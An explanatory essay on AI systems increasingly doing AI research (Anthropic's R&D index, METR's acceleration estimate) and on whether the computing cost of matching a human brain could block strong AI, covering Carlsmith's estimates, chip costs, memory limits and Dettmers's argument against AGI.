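AI companies now use their models to help develop new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

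Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The share of work Claude leads may also differ from its share of the progress, since a few decisions can matter more than hundreds of routine tasks.

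OpenAI has a more ambitious target. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. This target doesn't establish what OpenAI's models can do now.

The newest figures come from METR, an independent AI safety organisation that spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research. It published its findings on 5 November 2026, The Indian Express reports. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de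 sus modelos* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though it considers that percentage very uncertain.

The benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they measure tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

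Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, people using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. Amdahl's law could reconcile this with the slower overall progress. If AI made about half the necessary work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, the whole would go about 1.9 times faster. But the 12 is for the latest model, whereas the 1.9 covers a year, and people may be overestimating. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still judge their effect just as poorly.

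Faster progress isn't necessarily self-sustaining. Turing compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile. If the pile is too small, each neutron sets off less than one more on average, and the disturbance dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. Suppose every improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement half as large. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds 2, so AI would double the effect of each human contribution but couldn't keep progress going alone. If each improvement produced another at least as large, the total would grow without limit.

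We can't tell from the 1.9 which case we are in, because people still supply ideas and companies still buy computers. METR found that human researchers remain in control and use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

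## The cost of computing what a brain computes

Researchers could keep making progress and still end up with a program that needs too much computation to be practical. In *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, one commenter worried that cells might suit intelligence better than computers do, and another imagined Google running on Babbage's Analytical Engine. Babbage hoped the Engine would do about one addition a second. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a mid-range estimate, the Engine would take about 32 million years to do one second of a brain's work.

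The first commenter blamed the von Neumann architecture, the usual design for computers, which keeps the memory and the processor apart. Moving numbers between them often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic. In a brain, the synapses that store what a person has learned also do much of the computing, so less data has to move.

### Putting a number on the brain

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (single additions, multiplications and the like) per second are enough to match what a brain can do. Roughly, a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying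 the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives the two ends of the range.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. He adds that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

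We can get a rough price from Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. It does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. If it costs $30,000 and lasts five years, and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the chip costs about 75 cents an hour. The last column of the table shows how long one brain would take to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of a large training run.

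| Operations a second to match a brain | H100s at full speed | Power | Cost per hour | 5 × 10²⁶ operations in brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | One hundredth of a chip | 7 watts | Under 1 cent | 1.6 million years |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts | 75 cents | 16,000 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts | $75 | 160 years |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 megawatts | $750,000 | 6 days |

A brain runs on about 20 watts. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the power of the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, enough to power 47 million brains. If matching a brain takes 10²¹ operations a second, the whole site has barely enough computing power to match one.

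Chips rarely run at full speed. If they run at a fifth of it, every cost in the table is five times higher, and a machine could compete on cost with someone earning $15 an hour only if doing what a brain does takes fewer than about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That limit is only four times Carlsmith's middle value, so strong AI at human cost is much less certain than strong AI at a price a government or large company could pay.

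### The cost of memory

These figures leave out memory. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough of it and can move data fast enough to keep the processor busy, but he warns that real machines must meet those requirements too. He reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

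An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 1,250 of them, even if a single chip could do all the arithmetic. Together they would cost over $900 an hour and draw 875 kilowatts. On these numbers, the commenter was right to worry about the von Neumann architecture. But a thousand copies of the same trained system can share one stored set of weights, which spreads the cost. A mind might also work with far fewer stored numbers than a brain has synapses.

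### What would change the estimate

Some evidence suggests that a neuron is far more complicated than we currently think. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and needed networks of five to eight layers to do it accurately. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much simpler network was enough. If every neuron needs its own deep network, matching a brain would take far more computation.

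Modelling the chemistry inside synapses could raise the estimate further. If each of 10¹⁵ synapses took a million operations a second to model, the total would be 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith argues that the brain's slower chemical signals, separate from the usual signalling between neurons, add little to his range because a computer can update a slow process less often. A commenter in the thread imagined a worse case for a story, in which simplified simulations of a brain are stupid or unconscious and atom-by-atom ones are too slow to be useful. Nobody has emulated any brain well enough to rule this out.

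But both of these concerns are about imitating biology. A pocket calculator adds two numbers with a few thousand transistors, while a person doing the same sum uses a large part of a brain. Carlsmith says the most efficient way to do a task needn't resemble the brain's way, so his estimates don't give the minimum computing required. He also notes that it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary. A sceptic who argues that AI would need too much computing has to show that the amount is necessary, and evidence that neurons are complicated doesn't show this unless thinking depends on those complications.

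### The physical minimum

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each, about seven million times the minimum for one bit. An H100 at full speed uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, 35 times as much as the brain.

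One operation involves many bits, so the real gap between the chip and Landauer's limit is smaller. Even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, the chip would use more than 20,000 times the energy the limit requires. The comparison with the brain also depends on how many operations a second the brain is estimated to do. The chip already uses less energy per operation than the brain if the brain does only 10¹³ operations a second, but 3,500 times as much if the brain does 10¹⁷.

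Carlsmith uses Landauer's principle to look for an upper limit on how many operations a brain performs per second. The brain's twenty watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, so if each operation requires at least one erasure, that is also the limit on operations. He thinks the computing needed to match a brain is unlikely to exceed such a limit, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. One gap is that imitating a process can take much more computing than the process itself. A protein folds using a tiny amount of energy, but calculating its folding atom by atom can take a supercomputer weeks.

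### Dettmers and the end of cheap progress

The estimate matters less if hardware will keep improving. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that it won't. He is a researcher known for making AI models run on less hardware, and his case goes roughly as follows:

1. Computing takes place in physical space. A chip has to bring data together as well as do arithmetic on it, and smaller transistors make the arithmetic cheaper much faster than they make the movement cheaper.
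2. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per dollar in about 2018. Later gains came from features that work only once, such as storing numbers in 8 bits and then in 4.
3. Steady improvements in AI take exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to absorb that growth, but now companies have to pay for it.
4. Improvements in how engineers connect chips in racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027, which leaves one or two more years of scaling.

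The part about memory is hard to dispute. Dettmers illustrates it with caches, the small stores of data on a processor. Larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower, because the data has further to travel. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but nobody could supply it with data fast enough. The thread contains a similar idea, a law like the square-cube law under which computing becomes less efficient as machines grow.

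The claim about 2018 seems too strong. Carlsmith put the V100, a GPU from 2017, at about 10¹⁴ operations a second for $10,000. At the price assumed above, an H100 does about three times as many operations a second per dollar. Both figures are for 16-bit numbers, so the gain doesn't come from using fewer bits. Still, a threefold gain between chips released five years apart is slow by the industry's old standards.

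Dettmers also argues that human intelligence is at a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. If that is right, machines still don't share the limit, since a data centre can draw as much power as its owners can buy. His conclusion depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work such as folding laundry. A machine with the general intellectual ability of a human might be very bad at such work.

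A larger gap in the argument is that Dettmers never says how much computing human-level ability takes. If 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough and memory isn't the obstacle, today's hardware could run strong AI even if chips never improved again. If it takes 10²¹, a permanent halt in chip improvement would be a serious barrier.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' capacity, that running trained models often uses less than 10%, and that existing models reflect older hardware because developers trained them before the newest clusters were ready. Together AI sells computing and efficient software, so it has an interest in this view, but raising utilisation would bring real savings. Those savings are limited, because going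 from 20% to 100% would multiply the useful work by five and can happen only once.

A reader of the essay objected that Dettmers ignores analogue hardware such as memristors. A memristor's electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a number and compute with it in the same place. Memristors would address his point about moving data more directly than better software would. Dettmers and Fu later debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) and agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

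### Training and running

A high training cost is a different barrier from a high running cost. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A developer pays for training once, however many copies it then makes, but pays to run each copy for every hour it is in use. If a million copies are in use, a billion-dollar training run costs $1,000 per copy.

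About 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in four months at 20% utilisation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on "100K+" units. The Next Web (2026) points out that he could have meant chips or racks of 72 chips each, though 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips, far more than any known training cluster.

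If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, it does about 6 × 10²³ in its first twenty years, and a training run of this size does roughly 800 times as many. If a run that large doesn't produce a system with a 20-year-old's general ability, the problem is probably the training method, unless the estimate for the brain is far too low. The comparison favors the brain, because a child starts with everything evolution built in, while a network usually starts with random weights. If a brain does 10²¹ operations per second, the run does less than a thousandth of what the brain does in those twenty years.

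### Where the costs are heading

Chips are improving unevenly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that GPU memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, grows two- to threefold each generation. Memory latency, the delay before the data starts to arrive, has not improved. So Dettmers is right that moving data is a bottleneck, but GPUs are still improving.

*Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of slides by the computer architect John Hennessy (2026), shows that the time between generations of chip technology is getting longer. He puts the growth in AI's demand for computing at fourfold a year, about double the growth rate for GPUs. At that pace, demand would outgrow the fivefold gain from perfect utilisation in little more than a year.

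Companies have made up the difference by building more data centres. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts under construction, as much power as three billion brains use, and forecast growth of 50 gigawatts in 2027. It was less sure about 2028 because a long freeze on permits in Texas had become the biggest risk to American construction.

Software has also cut the cost of running a model. The price per token (a short piece of text) for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Some of that drop may come from companies accepting lower profits. A clearer example is Dettmers's own January 2026 post, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, which describes raising a small model's score on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench from 0% to 24%. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model,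 scored about 25% at the time. The small model's first improvements came from simple repairs to the software around it, such as correcting the names of functions it had copied wrongly.

Dettmers allowed for scaling to continue until the end of 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose during 2026, which doesn't look like the plateau he thought he saw in late 2025.

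### A barrier that moves

Cost could rule out strong AI while still allowing brains and ordinary computers. Brains avoid the problem because their cells store and process information in the same place, using very little power. Ordinary computers avoid it because most of their jobs need far less computing than a mind might. But cost is a matter of degree. A government could afford a machine that costs $75,000 an hour this year, even if a small business could not, and a hundredfold improvement in software would bring it within reach of many companies. To establish that the barrier is permanent, someone would have to show that a mind needs a very large amount of computing and that neither better hardware nor better software can make that computing much cheaper.

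Even then, the barrier would apply only to conventional hardware. Neuromorphic chips, an alternative, put memory and computing together as neurons do, but they are still far less efficient than a brain. Intel's 2024 Hala Point system has 1.15 billion simplified neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. At that rate, a system with as many neurons as a human brain would draw about 190 kilowatts.

Living neurons avoid the problem because they already compute as efficiently as a brain does. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 neurons growing on a chip had got better at the video game Pong. This is very far from strong AI. The commenter who proposed the barrier also warned that builders might have little control over the brains they grew, especially if molecular engineering proved impossible.
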